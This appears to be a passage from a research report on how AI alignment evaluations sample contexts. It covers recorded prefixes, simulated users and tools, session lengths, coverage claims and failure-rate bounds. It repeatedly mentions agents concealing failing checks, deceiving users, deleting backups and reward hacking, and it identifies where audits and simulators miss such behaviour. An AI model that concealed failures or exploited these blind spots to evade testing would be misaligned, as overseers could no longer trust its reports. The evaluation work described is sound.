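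*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson et al., 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service divides its audits this way. The agency audits a random sample of taxpayers, divided into groups, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It chooses other audits by risk, to recover as much money as possible. Using the agency's records, Henderson et al. found that a single programme combining random and targeted audits could collect revenue more efficiently while keeping the estimate accurate.

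Zhao likewise argues that one set of tests can serve both purposes if evaluators correct for how they chose the tests, and Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations could oversample risky groups and then adjust the result. To make that correction, evaluators need to know what share of real use the tested cases represent. That share isn't known for scenarios an auditor invents, so it is safer to give those a separate search budget.

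## How are long conversations, simulated users and tool environments sampled?

The allocation formulas assume that evaluators can draw a context from any group at will. This is easy for single messages, but in a long interaction the target model helps create its own later contexts, so evaluators can't list the inputs in advance. If the coding agent reports the failing checks at message 12, the developer may fix them right away, and the tense exchange at message 40 may never happen.

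The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of terms from both sides:

P(trajectory) = product over all turns of P(next input | history) × P(model's reply | history)

At each turn, the model receives a user message or a tool result. Evaluators control only how those inputs are produced. The replies come from the model, so testing a new model changes both the replies and the conversations that result. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance at each turn of replying in a way that would take the conversation off its recorded path. The chance that it would still be on that path after 39 replies is 0.95³⁹, or about 14%.

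### Replaying a recording or starting from the beginning

Evaluators can take the start of a recorded interaction and have the model continue it, as OpenAI did for its chat forecasts, or they can generate the whole interaction with a simulated user and simulated tools.

A prefix is the saved opening of a real conversation with an older model, so evaluators can test a new model at message 40 by generating only one reply. Every model tested also gets exactly the same context. But a prefix covers only situations that the older model got into. If the new model would have deleted a backup at message 10, a replay from message 40 won't reveal it. Evaluators may also fault the new model for how it behaves in a bad situation that it would never have created.

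A fresh run shows how the new model behaves from the start, including its early mistakes and any recovery from them. However, the user's messages and the tool results may all be artificial, and an unrealistic message early on affects everything after it. Fresh runs also test two models on different questions, because the questions depend on each model's earlier replies.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) gave nine models 2,620 problems, each with a vague opening request and two follow-ups that a simulated user wrote in response to the conversation so far. The best model satisfied 69.6% of the individual requests but completed all three in only 39.8% of dialogues. Every model did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening requests, which a test made only of opening requests would have missed. However, the follow-ups were different questions from the opening requests, and each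 model received its own, so harder questions, rather than the length of the conversation, could explain part of the drop.

### Drawing turns or drawing conversations

Evaluators who sample from records have to decide whether to draw individual turns or whole conversations. For example, a set of records might contain 90 conversations with 2 user turns each and 10 with 50 user turns each. The short conversations contain 180 turns in total and the long ones 500. If every turn is equally likely to be drawn, on average 74% of draws (500 of 680) will come from long conversations, compared with 10% if every conversation is equally likely.

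Statisticians call the first result *length-biased sampling*. A randomly drawn turn is L times as likely to come from a conversation with L turns as from a conversation with one turn. In this example, the average conversation has 6.8 turns, but a sampled turn comes, on average, from a conversation with about 37 turns.

The choice can greatly change the reported failure rate. Suppose the model fails in 0.1% of turns in short conversations and 1% of turns in long ones, and that failures are independent across turns.

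| What evaluators draw | Share from long conversations | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Turns, all equally likely | 74% | 0.76% of turns fail |
| A conversation, then one of its turns at random | 10% | 0.19% of turns fail |
| Whole conversations | 10% | 4.1% contain at least one failure |

All three figures are correct. The first is the right one for predicting how many bad replies the product will produce, and the third for predicting how many conversations will go wrong. The second gives each conversation equal weight but covers only one moment in it, so it describes neither total very well.

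Evaluators who drew turns can recover the second figure by weighting each turn by 1/L, though they lose precision. In the example, 1,000 randomly drawn turns would be about as informative as 325 drawn by the second method, because most of the 1,000 come from long conversations and get very little weight.

Length bias also affects published figures about agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 random tool calls from its API, and nearly half of them are for software engineering. Anthropic had no reliable way to group API requests into sessions, and it warns that sampling by tool call over-represents work with many steps. If coding sessions averaged 50 calls and other sessions 10, coding could account for half of the calls but only a sixth of the sessions.

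The label "user" can mislead in agent records, because it also covers reminders, instructions and scheduled prompts that the surrounding software sends automatically. *TraceDance* (2026) measured the share of "user" messages that users had written in sessions from Claude Code and from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. It was 74.8% for Claude Code but only 30.8% for OpenClaw. An evaluator who drew OpenClaw "user" messages at random would therefore pick an automatic one more than two thirds of the time.

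Coding sessions are clustered by repository. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* combines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, drawn from two public collections. One of these, SWE-chat, supplied 28% of the sessions but only 12% of the repositories. Giving every session an equal chance of selection therefore favours a few projects with many recorded sessions, which may resemble one another.

### Choosing where to cut

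Many turns in a long conversation give evaluators very little information. A replay that stops at "thanks, that works" will rarely separate a good model from a bad one. In September 2026, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta published *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, a study of a more selective approach. They wanted to predict how changes to a chat assistant would affect user engagement before testing them on real users.

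A judge model read each complete recorded conversation and rated every user turn on whether the next reply could materially change the user's progress and whether weaker and stronger assistants would probably respond differently. It gave high ratings to turns that called for planning or for repairing a misunderstanding, and low ratings to greetings. For turns rated at least 3 out of 5, it also scored features such as how much the turn depended on earlier context. The researchers multiplied these scores, cut the conversation at the turn with the highest product, and had each candidate model write a new reply in place of the recorded one.

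They also ranked whole conversations by these scores and compared the top-ranked ones with random samples of the same size. The table gives F1 scores for how well the resulting predictions matched 130 comparisons in real experiments. F1 combines how often the confident predictions were right with how many of the real changes they covered.

| Conversations in the test | Chosen at random | Most critical first |
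|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.4% | 66.3% |
| 500 | 59.5% | 74.7% |
| 1,000 | 65.3% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 (the whole pool) | 77.6% | 77.6% |

Careful selection helped most when the test was small. But these results concern which conversations to include, and the evidence about where to cut them is much weaker. On 243 past comparisons, a set of tests that cut conversations at the critical turn scored 66.2%, and a set that cut them at the last user turn scored 65.3%. The two sets also differed in size and in the conversations they contained, so the small gap may have another cause.

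Continuing conversations past the cut made more difference. With 1,000 conversations, the score rose from 68.2% for a single reply to 81.9% when a simulated user added three more turns, then fell to 76.2% with eight. For the same number of scored replies, 250 conversations with three extra turns scored 79.8%, compared with 68.2% for 1,000 conversations without any. But on a broader set of 218 comparisons, three extra turns raised the score by only 6.6 points, with an uncertainty range of −6.7 to +23.7 points.

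Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from extra turns in their early experiments, so it is unclear whether alignment tests need them. The two studies predicted different things. Meta's scoring model estimated whether a user would return within six hours. Li and colleagues point out that someone may return because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't.

An alignment evaluator could ask a judge to find the turns where an agent has the best opportunity to hide a failure. This would be a good way to search for failures, but it has two drawbacks as a sampling method. The judge picks turns from an old session whose outcome is already known, so it will favour those that look decisive in hindsight, and a new model's decisive turn may come elsewhere. The selected turns are also deliberately unusual, so to estimate a rate for ordinary use, evaluators would have to give every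 other turn some chance of being selected and apply importance weights.

### Inventing a user

Any test that goes beyond the recording needs someone to write the user's next message. Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, assembles each simulated user from a few parts:

- a persona, with a role, a level of knowledge, a style of speech and a language
- one of five kinds of goal: finding information, getting something done, doing both in turn, comparing options or fixing a problem
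- a manner, such as sceptical, impatient or friendly
- patience, set between 2 and 8 turns
- how far the conversation may drift before the user gives up

Maiorano arrived at the five goals over more than ten rounds of testing on one company's product, adding a new one whenever failures didn't fit the existing list. Evaluators can easily vary a profile like this systematically, but it doesn't show how common each kind of user is. The patience setting also limits how long the tests can be, since a simulated user who gives up after 8 turns will never reach message 40.

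Evaluators can instead take goals from real conversations. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 795 conversations from four public collections. A language model read each one and described the user's aim, behaviour, tone and persona in two to four sentences. A simulator then played that user. The assistant's side stayed close to the recorded conversation, so that the simulated and real users responded to the same situation.

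Simulated users resembled real users far less when the model wasn't given a goal. When Claude Sonnet 4 played users from the Chatbot Arena collection, a judge rated its similarity to the real user at 0.446 out of 1 with the full description, 0.378 with only a short topic, and 0.018 when it was told only to "act as a user".

A simulated user can sound more human while behaving less like the person it simulates. On ClariQ, a collection of conversations with clarifying questions, the judge had to choose which of two users seemed more human. It preferred the simulator to the real person 62% of the time when the simulator had the full description and 84% when it had only a topic. But with only a topic, the simulator was less like the real user, since it didn't have the person's actual aim and wrote about something slightly different.

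The judge in those comparisons was also Claude Sonnet 4, which may have favoured its own writing. When GPT-4o played the users, its average similarity score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on which model judged it. The judge's similarity scores did agree reasonably well with those of human experts, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.70. A tidy summary of someone's aim can still remove the confusion and contradictions in what they wrote, and these may be why an assistant fails.

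### Do simulated users behave like people?

The best direct comparison of human and simulated users is in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, all with the same customer-service agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. They then put 31 simulators through the same tasks. On a similarity index from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

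GPT-4o, an older but widely used simulator, differed from the human customers in several ways.

| Share of user messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People pushed back when the agent got something wrong, whereas simulators often politely switched to another approach. Simulators also offered details that customers usually give only when asked. These habits made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people.

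A cooperative simulator narrows the sample more with every turn. If messages were independent, three short messages in a row would occur about 2.4% of the time at the human rate and once in a million at GPT-4o's. An evaluator could run thousands of simulated sessions and never see the run of curt replies that preceded the billing developer's message 40. Importance weights couldn't correct for this, because the sample would contain no such sessions to weight.

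Leaving out the most dangerous group may distort the estimated overall failure rate only modestly. In the earlier invented population of coding sessions, a simulator that never produced impatient users would lower the estimate from about 24 to about 19 failures per 100,000. But the highest failure rate the evaluator could find would fall from one in twenty to one in a thousand.

Telling a simulator to be less polite doesn't reliably make it more like a human user. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to humans fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models weren't consistently better simulators either. The human baseline is also limited, because paid participants playing a customer have no real money or holiday at stake and may be calmer than people who do.

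The simulator's errors vary by task and user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the simulator moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a test that relies on them will be least accurate for those users.

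Most simulators also wait for the agent to finish before they reply, but real users sometimes interrupt. In Anthropic's data from Claude Code, people with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent work without approving each action, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for newer users. To reproduce this, a simulator would need to decide when to watch, approve or interrupt, as well as what to write.

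These comparisons show that simulators distort how often agents succeed, but none of them measured misaligned behaviour. Since simulators distort success rates, they probably also distort how often agents deceive or overstep.

### Users who change during a conversation

A user who starts out vague may become precise three messages later. An evaluator who gives each simulated user one fixed persona will miss this change, even if the personas are drawn in exactly the right proportions. The first messages will be realistic as a group, but the conversation histories that follow won't be.

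In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in 20,859 sessions with a coding assistant used inside a company. They classified developers' bug descriptions by whether they were clear or vague, and by whether the developer offered no theory of the cause, a correct theory, one that was off target or one that was firmly wrong. The combinations give eight personas. Suppose a program exports dates one day early because it converts the time zone twice. A clear and correct user reports the early dates and suggests double conversion as the cause. A vague and firmly wrong user says the export looks off and insists the template is to blame.

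Of the 13,530 sessions that changed code, 53% opened with a clear description and no theory, and only 19% opened with a user who was both clear and correct. The user stayed clear and correct for five consecutive turns on the same issue in only 0.72% of these sessions, partly because some were too short. Among sessions that lasted long enough, the figure was still only 2.81%. According to Wu and colleagues, most existing tests use a user who is clear and correct throughout.

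For each task, the researchers draw an opening persona for the simulated user and then a sequence of later ones, based on how often real developers moved from one persona to another. Before testing begins, they draw the full sequence and fix which facts the simulated user may reveal. Every agent therefore meets the same changes of persona on the same schedule, while the simulator still adapts its wording and choice of facts to what the agent has done. This makes comparisons between agents fairer than they usually are when each agent gets a freshly generated conversation.

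Four agents tried 50 bug-fixing tasks with both kinds of user. An agent scored 1 for fixing a bug on the first turn and 0.2 for fixing it on the fifth. Turns in which it changed no code counted as half a turn.

| Agent | Always clear and correct | Changing persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

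Three of the four agents did better with the idealised user, by quite different amounts. Kimi-K3 did worse, but fifty tasks are too few to make much of that. The method would suit alignment tests well, but the eight personas describe only how clearly and correctly a developer explains a bug. An evaluator interested in concealment would also want to measure how users move between calm, impatient and angry. One possible starting point is the work of Baumann and colleagues, who labelled SWE-chat sessions with personas such as "vague requester", "mind changer" and "expert nitpicker". They gave each session a single label, though, which can't show when the user changed.

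### Simulating the tools

What an agent sees next depends on tool results as much as on the user. If it searches a folder that the original agent never opened, the recording contains no result to return. Evaluators can't safely connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because it might cause the harm they are trying to predict, such as leaking data or damaging something. They usually can't recreate the whole original environment either, because a session may depend on websites, databases and services that have since changed.

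Petri's auditor handles this by making up the tool results. Williams and colleagues tried to make invented results more accurate, using about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees who were working with the company's coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the originals. GPT-5.5 then continued from the same prefixes, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with up to four aids:

- **The original trajectory.** If GPT-5.5 makes the same call as the original agent, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can adapt the old one. It can also reproduce a temporary breakdown, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misalignment.
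- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy of the project in an isolated container, including files that the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history. It can run commands there and return the real output, as long as they don't need the network.
- **A database of past calls and results.** Examples from other sessions show what a given tool's output normally looks like.
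- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

To measure realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge the shared prefix and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also helped when tested separately.

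This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the simulated results were correct. A false search result can look plausible and still change what the agent does next. The simulator and the judge also ran on the same model, and the team adjusted the instructions for both over eight rounds, so a different judge might detect more. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original data, which is a better check on the results.

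The researchers acknowledge that the first of these aids works less well when the new model takes a substantially different path from the old one. The simulation is therefore probably least faithful in the cases that matter most, where the new model does something its predecessor didn't. The team also sampled only sessions for which it had the complete code, so work in which the agent mostly used outside services may have been harder to include.

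Evaluators also have to choose which tools to offer. Gholami and colleagues took theirs from a public catalogue of web services. They started each problem with one or two small sets of related functions, then added every other function of the same tools. A typical problem had 15 functions, and the average was 26.5. This method produces great variety, but a catalogue lists an obscure sports feed on the same terms as a service with millions of users.

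The tools in real coding sessions are much less varied. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 28.5 million tool calls by cloud coding agents on GitHub. Reading, searching and editing files made up 39.9% of them and running shell commands 37.4%, while GitHub operations such as commenting made up 3.8%. Sampling tools in proportion to their use would produce mostly file operations and shell commands. It would also produce few irreversible actions, since only 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's API sample appeared irreversible, or about eight in every 1,000. The UK AI Security Institute's coding-agent scenarios avoid this shortage because researchers write the situations they want to test, but how often those situations arise in real use is unknown.

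### How long are real agent sessions?

Published figures for 2026 vary with the product and with what researchers count.

| Sessions | User messages, average | Tool calls, average |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, in *TraceDance* | 3.3 | 22.2 |
| Cloud agents on GitHub, in *AgentLogs* | not given | 45.6 |
| Claude Code, in *TraceDance* | 5.8 | 52.4 |
| Claude and Codex coding sessions, in *TraceLab* (2026) | more than 9 | about 100 |

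Sessions in *TraceLab* averaged just over 9 requests, with an average of 11 tool calls per request. Multiplying these gives roughly 100 tool calls per session. In *TraceDance*, the average Claude Code session ended with about 62,000 tokens in context.

A few very long sessions pull these averages up. In the Copilot data, the median session had 3 user turns. In *TraceLab*, 1% of sessions had at least 137 requests, or about 1,500 tool calls at the average rate. These sessions must account for about one request in seven, so evaluators will see very long sessions much more often if they draw turns at random than if they draw sessions.

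Most alignment tests are shorter than a typical real session, but not all are. OpenAI's chat forecasts use one new reply after a real conversation prefix, which may be long. Google DeepMind's trained searchers wrote one or two messages. Petri's default limit of 30 turns would cover most real sessions if a turn meant a user message. But if the auditor also uses a turn for each round of tool results, 30 turns is only slightly more than the average of 23.7 agent turns per Claude Code session in *TraceDance*.

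Even on the generous reading, the limit leaves out a noticeable part of real use. Each session in the longest 1% has at least 107 requests after the thirtieth. These later requests make up at least a tenth of all requests in *TraceLab*, not counting any from slightly shorter sessions.

Tests of coding ability show that longer simulated sessions are practical. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated developer reveals requirements gradually and inspects the agent's work. The average trial had about 7 user messages. In one of the longest, which had 27, the agent took more than 1,000 steps and the simulated developer made 332 tool calls to check the agent's work.

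The length of a test can also change which model looks better. In UserSWE, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 23 of the 72 tasks on the first turn and GPT-6 Astra solved 9. By the eighth turn, Astra had solved 59 and Fable 5.1 55. Nobody has published a similar comparison for misbehaviour, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to rank the same after forty turns as after one.

Evaluators who want to match the length of real sessions need to specify how they measure it. In *TraceDance*, OpenClaw sessions had more input messages than Claude Code sessions (10.7 against 7.8, counting automatic messages) but less than half as many tool calls. Measured by time, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The research organisation METR measures a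 task by how long it would take a person. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours about half the time, but that figure is a poor guide to how long the agent itself would run.

Using recorded prefixes takes the least computation of any way to test the longest sessions in this range. An evaluator can sort sessions by the number of messages so far, sample some with more than 100, and generate one reply in each instead of running 1,500 tool calls. But the old model will have made all the earlier decisions, so evaluators have to run at least some sessions from the beginning to find out what state a new model would reach after 100 messages of its own.

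## What can honestly be claimed about coverage?

Even after an evaluator has replayed old conversations, run new ones and searched for the worst cases, a claim of "95% coverage" means little unless the evaluator says 95% of what. The same tests can cover nearly all of one set of cases and almost none of another.

### Four ways to count

| What the evaluator counts | What a high figure supports | How it can mislead |
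|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic in the sampling frame | An estimate of how often failures occur in use | The missing traffic may contain the worst contexts |
| Share of listed feature combinations tried | A statement that few listed combinations went untried | The list may omit a feature that matters |
| Share of a declared operating domain tried | A statement about use inside that domain | Users may leave the domain |
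| Number of failure types found | A statement that these failures exist | Nobody knows how many types there are |

Share of traffic is the natural choice for estimating prevalence, but even a very high share is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the sampling frame includes a share c of all use, and the tests limit the failure rate inside the frame to p. Without further assumptions, the evaluator can say only that

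prevalence ≤ c × p + (1 − c)

because every context outside the frame might fail. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 tests without a failure give a p of 3 per 100,000. If the frame includes 99% of use, the limit on prevalence is about 1,003 per 100,000, or 1%. The excluded contexts almost certainly don't fail every time, but the tests provide no evidence about them. In the earlier invented population of coding sessions, an evaluator could leave out every long session with an impatient user and failing checks and still report 99.9% coverage. The agent fails in one in twenty of those sessions.

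Coverage of feature combinations depends on how many features the evaluator combines. The covering array of 25 coding tests includes 100% of the pairs of values, 20% of the triples and 0.16% of the full combinations. If the evaluator listed a seventh feature with five values, the same 25 tests would include only 0.03% of the full combinations. An evaluator can therefore raise this percentage by listing fewer features.

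A count of failure types has no denominator. It can rise because the model got worse, because the search got better, or because someone split "deception" into five categories. OpenAI instead calculated how common a failure type could be without its audit finding it.

### How common could an undiscovered failure be?

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues publicly predicted that it would contain no new type of misalignment above a certain rate. They counted a type as new if it fitted none of the 20 categories they already tracked. The audit covered about 700,000 samples of real use.

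The team assumed that there were at most 10 new types and that the audit would find any that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. It accepted a 5% chance that at least one sufficiently common type would occur fewer than 10 times. That chance is no more than the sum of the chances for each type, so the team allowed each type a tenth of the 5%, or 0.5%.

If a type has a true rate of θ, its number of occurrences K in N samples follows the binomial distribution. The chance of fewer than 10 occurrences is

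P(K < 10) = Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 9

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N. The threshold is the θ at which this chance is 0.005. When N is very large and θ very small, the sum depends almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences, λ = Nθ, and the condition becomes

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005

| Expected occurrences, λ | Rate per 100,000 | Chance of fewer than 10 |
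|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 46% |
| 15 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 20 | 2.86 | 0.5% |

The solution is λ ≈ 20, which gives a threshold of 20/700,000, or 0.00286%. Because the audit found no new type, the team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any new type that occurs in at least about 1 in 35,000 samples, if the assumptions hold. A type that occurs once in 100,000 samples would probably not have reached ten occurrences. Ten types just below the threshold could together affect nearly 29 samples in every 100,000.

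The 3/n rule would give a limit of 0.0004% for a single type that the audit could recognise from one example. Most of the sevenfold difference comes from requiring ten occurrences instead of one. The cap on the number of types matters much less, since raising it from 10 to 100 would move the threshold only to about 0.0034%.

The weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a type that occurs ten times among 700,000 samples. The main evidence for it is the audit's one retrospective success, with calculator hacking. If the audit needed 100 occurrences to notice a type, the threshold would be about 0.018%, more than six times higher. The team could test this by planting ten examples of an unfamiliar failure in the sample and checking whether the audit reports them.

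The result also applies only to the filtered ChatGPT traffic in the sampling frame, between 7 and 21 days after release. It is not evidence about OpenAI's coding agent, or about a failure that first appears in the second month. The result depends on how broad the existing categories are, because a new form of deceit doesn't count as new if reviewers file it under "lying about tools".

### Estimating what the sample missed

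OpenAI's threshold limits how common each undiscovered type can be. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the combined rate of all undiscovered types. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they haven't seen.

Let n be the number of randomly drawn conversations and f₁ the number of failure types that occurred in exactly one of them. Then

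chance that the next conversation shows an unseen type ≈ f₁/n

If 12 failure types each occurred once in 100,000 conversations, the estimate is 12/100,000, or 0.012%.

We can see why this works by treating each of the 100,000 conversations in turn as if it had come last. It would have shown a new type of failure only if that type occurred nowhere else in the sample. That is true of 12 conversations, assuming that none contains two of the one-off types, so 12 out of 100,000 would have shown a new type.

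At that rate, the developer should expect about 120 of the next million conversations to show a type that the tests didn't find. All 120 could show the same type, or each could show a different one, and the estimate doesn't show how harmful these types are. The estimate is also rough, because another sample of the same size could easily have had 6 or 20 types that appeared only once.

The estimate needs a random sample. A search like Huang and colleagues', which settles on whichever pattern works, would find few one-off failures no matter how many types remained undiscovered. The evaluator also has to record failures that occur only once. An audit that reports a type only after ten occurrences will have an f₁ of zero, so the formula will wrongly estimate that nothing is left to find. The same happens when a judge puts twelve unrelated oddities into one "other" category. If a random sample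 contains no failures, the 3/n rule is more informative because it still gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

### How aviation and driving declare a domain

Makers of self-driving cars and aircraft systems first write down the conditions in which the system is meant to work, then test against that description. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*, or ODD. For a self-driving car, the ODD might be motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a car that is safe in those conditions may not be safe on city streets or in bad weather.

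The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects companies to show that their test data cover the whole domain with enough "completeness and representativeness", but it doesn't specify how. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center check completeness by dividing the domain into small bins and listing those with no tests. They tried this method on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

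The domain has five variables. The researchers divided the other aircraft's relative altitude into 100 bins, the two aircraft's vertical speeds into 32 each, and the time until their closest approach into 60. The system's previous advice has nine possible values, so there are 55,296,000 combinations in total. In the scenarios they studied, the other aircraft always flew level, so its vertical speed needed only one bin. They also ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 combinations.

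Next, they used physics to remove encounters that couldn't become dangerous. Their aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, and they define a near collision as a vertical gap of under 100 feet. With τ seconds left, a near collision is possible only if the current gap is no more than

100 + (3,200/60) × τ feet

With 10 seconds left, that is about 633 feet. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

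They then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data filled only 2,001 of the 76,416 bins (2.62%). More than two thirds of all the bins it filled had been removed as irrelevant. The earlier simulations weren't designed to cover the domain, so the low figure is unsurprising. The list of 74,415 empty bins is more useful than the percentage, because engineers can turn each empty bin into a new test.

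Stefani and colleagues say their method reduces the number of combinations without losing any that matter for safety. That is plausible for the altitude limit but not true of the earlier cut from 55 million to 192,000 combinations, because even 100% coverage would leave out every encounter with a climbing or descending intruder. A bin also counts as covered after a single data point, even if the system gave the wrong advice. The researchers accept that coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

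Tests can cover a whole domain and still give a misleading failure rate. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that correctly classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both sets fully cover the domain, but neither matches Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. Wiesbrock adds probabilities to the description of the domain, including dependencies such as the one between season and temperature, and samples tests from the resulting distribution. Evaluators of AI assistants could do the same with usage data.

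### Does a general assistant have a domain?

One objection is that a general assistant has no bounded domain, because people can ask it anything. Khlaaf, who wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits, replies that this is why the risks of general models have been impossible to assess. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that developers should assess each intended application separately, considering its users, the parts of the system exposed to them, the groups it might harm and the assets at risk. They need not first work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

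This answer works well for a product with a limited job. The company that runs the billing agent can specify its tools, permissions and maximum session length, and enforce all three in software. The answer works less well for a consumer chatbot, which is meant for conversation about almost anything. Evaluators can make a useful list of subjects, such as medicine, law and schoolwork, but users move between them without saying so.

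The aviation method is also hard to transfer. It works for variables that have a natural order, such as altitude or the number of messages so far. Stefani and colleagues exclude purely categorical variables, and many features of an AI agent's context, such as the kind of task, are categorical. Evaluators also have no limit comparable to a maximum climb rate that would let them prove that a certain mix of user, task and tools can't lead to deception. They can rule out impossible combinations, such as a read-only agent that edits files, but probably not much more.

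*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and reaches a similar compromise. Established methods don't require testers to list every possible behaviour, but the space of behaviours must be bounded well enough for a sample to represent the rest. Agents make this condition harder to meet because they choose their own sources and tools. Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented record doesn't support broad claims about whole systems. Once the methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as claims about a bounded mission or about limits that software enforces while the agent runs.

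Developers of general assistants can realistically declare a domain for individual products and perhaps for parts of a chatbot's use. They can't enforce every boundary, since no setting keeps users calm or the stakes low, but they can measure how often real use falls outside the domain. If 3% of sessions run longer than any test did, the developer should report that figure alongside the test results.

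### Certified bounds for conversations

Mathematical guarantees, which might seem to avoid the problem of choosing a denominator, can be weak, and they weaken as conversations get longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* guarantees that GPT-4o has at least a 55% chance of staying safe against an attacker over 5 turns and 32% over 10. For Llama-2-7B, the guaranteed minimum falls from 36% over 5 turns to 2% over 20. Under an attack that gradually escalates from harmless requests to harmful ones, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of 5-turn conversations and 62% of 10-turn ones.

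The guarantee depends on several restrictive assumptions:

- **The attacker.** In the main experiments, the attacker can change at most five characters of each reference message. Real attackers write whatever they like, and the gradual attack falls outside the guarantee.
- **The judge.** A detector based on refusal phrases and a list of unsafe keywords decides what is safe. An agent that politely conceals failing checks would probably pass.
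- **The kinds of conversation.** The researchers grouped conversations into four clusters using 500 safe ones. They acknowledge that an attacker may steer the model into territory that none of these represent.
- **The estimates.** The proof needs the lowest chance of staying safe anywhere in a cluster. The experiments estimate it from 100 samples per cluster, which could easily miss the worst spot.

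The last assumption would matter even if the model never failed. With no failures in 100 samples, the 3/n rule gives a lower limit of 97% per turn, or only 54% when multiplied over 20 turns. The paper also derives conditions under which general properties of the model would guarantee a minimum, but in many practical settings that minimum is zero. "Certified" here means a proof whose inputs are sampled estimates, and the result covers small typing changes, not conversations in general.

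### What can undo a claim after testing

A claim that is accurate on release day can be wrong a month later because usage has changed. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, seasonal changes and new third-party tools among the things that can change what people ask for. In the earlier example with 10,000 tests, the assistant failed 100 times as often in agent sessions as in everyday chats, and its overall failure rate was 0.056%. If agent sessions grew from 1% to 5% of use and everyday chats shrank to 86%, the same model's overall failure rate would be 0.135%, more than twice as high. A developer who publishes the failure rate for each group lets readers recalculate the overall rate when usage changes.

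New tools pose a harder problem because they create contexts with no measured rate to include in the sum. If the billing agent gains access to customers' email, tests without email can't show how the agent will use it. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations, even if evaluators oversample the risky ones, may not bring out failures that depend on a model's new abilities.

An agent can also change without an announced update. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps memories between sessions is a different system from one week to the next. They recommend setting conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A claim about the billing agent might expire when its developer changes the model, the system prompt or the tools, or when more than 2% of sessions exceed the tested length.

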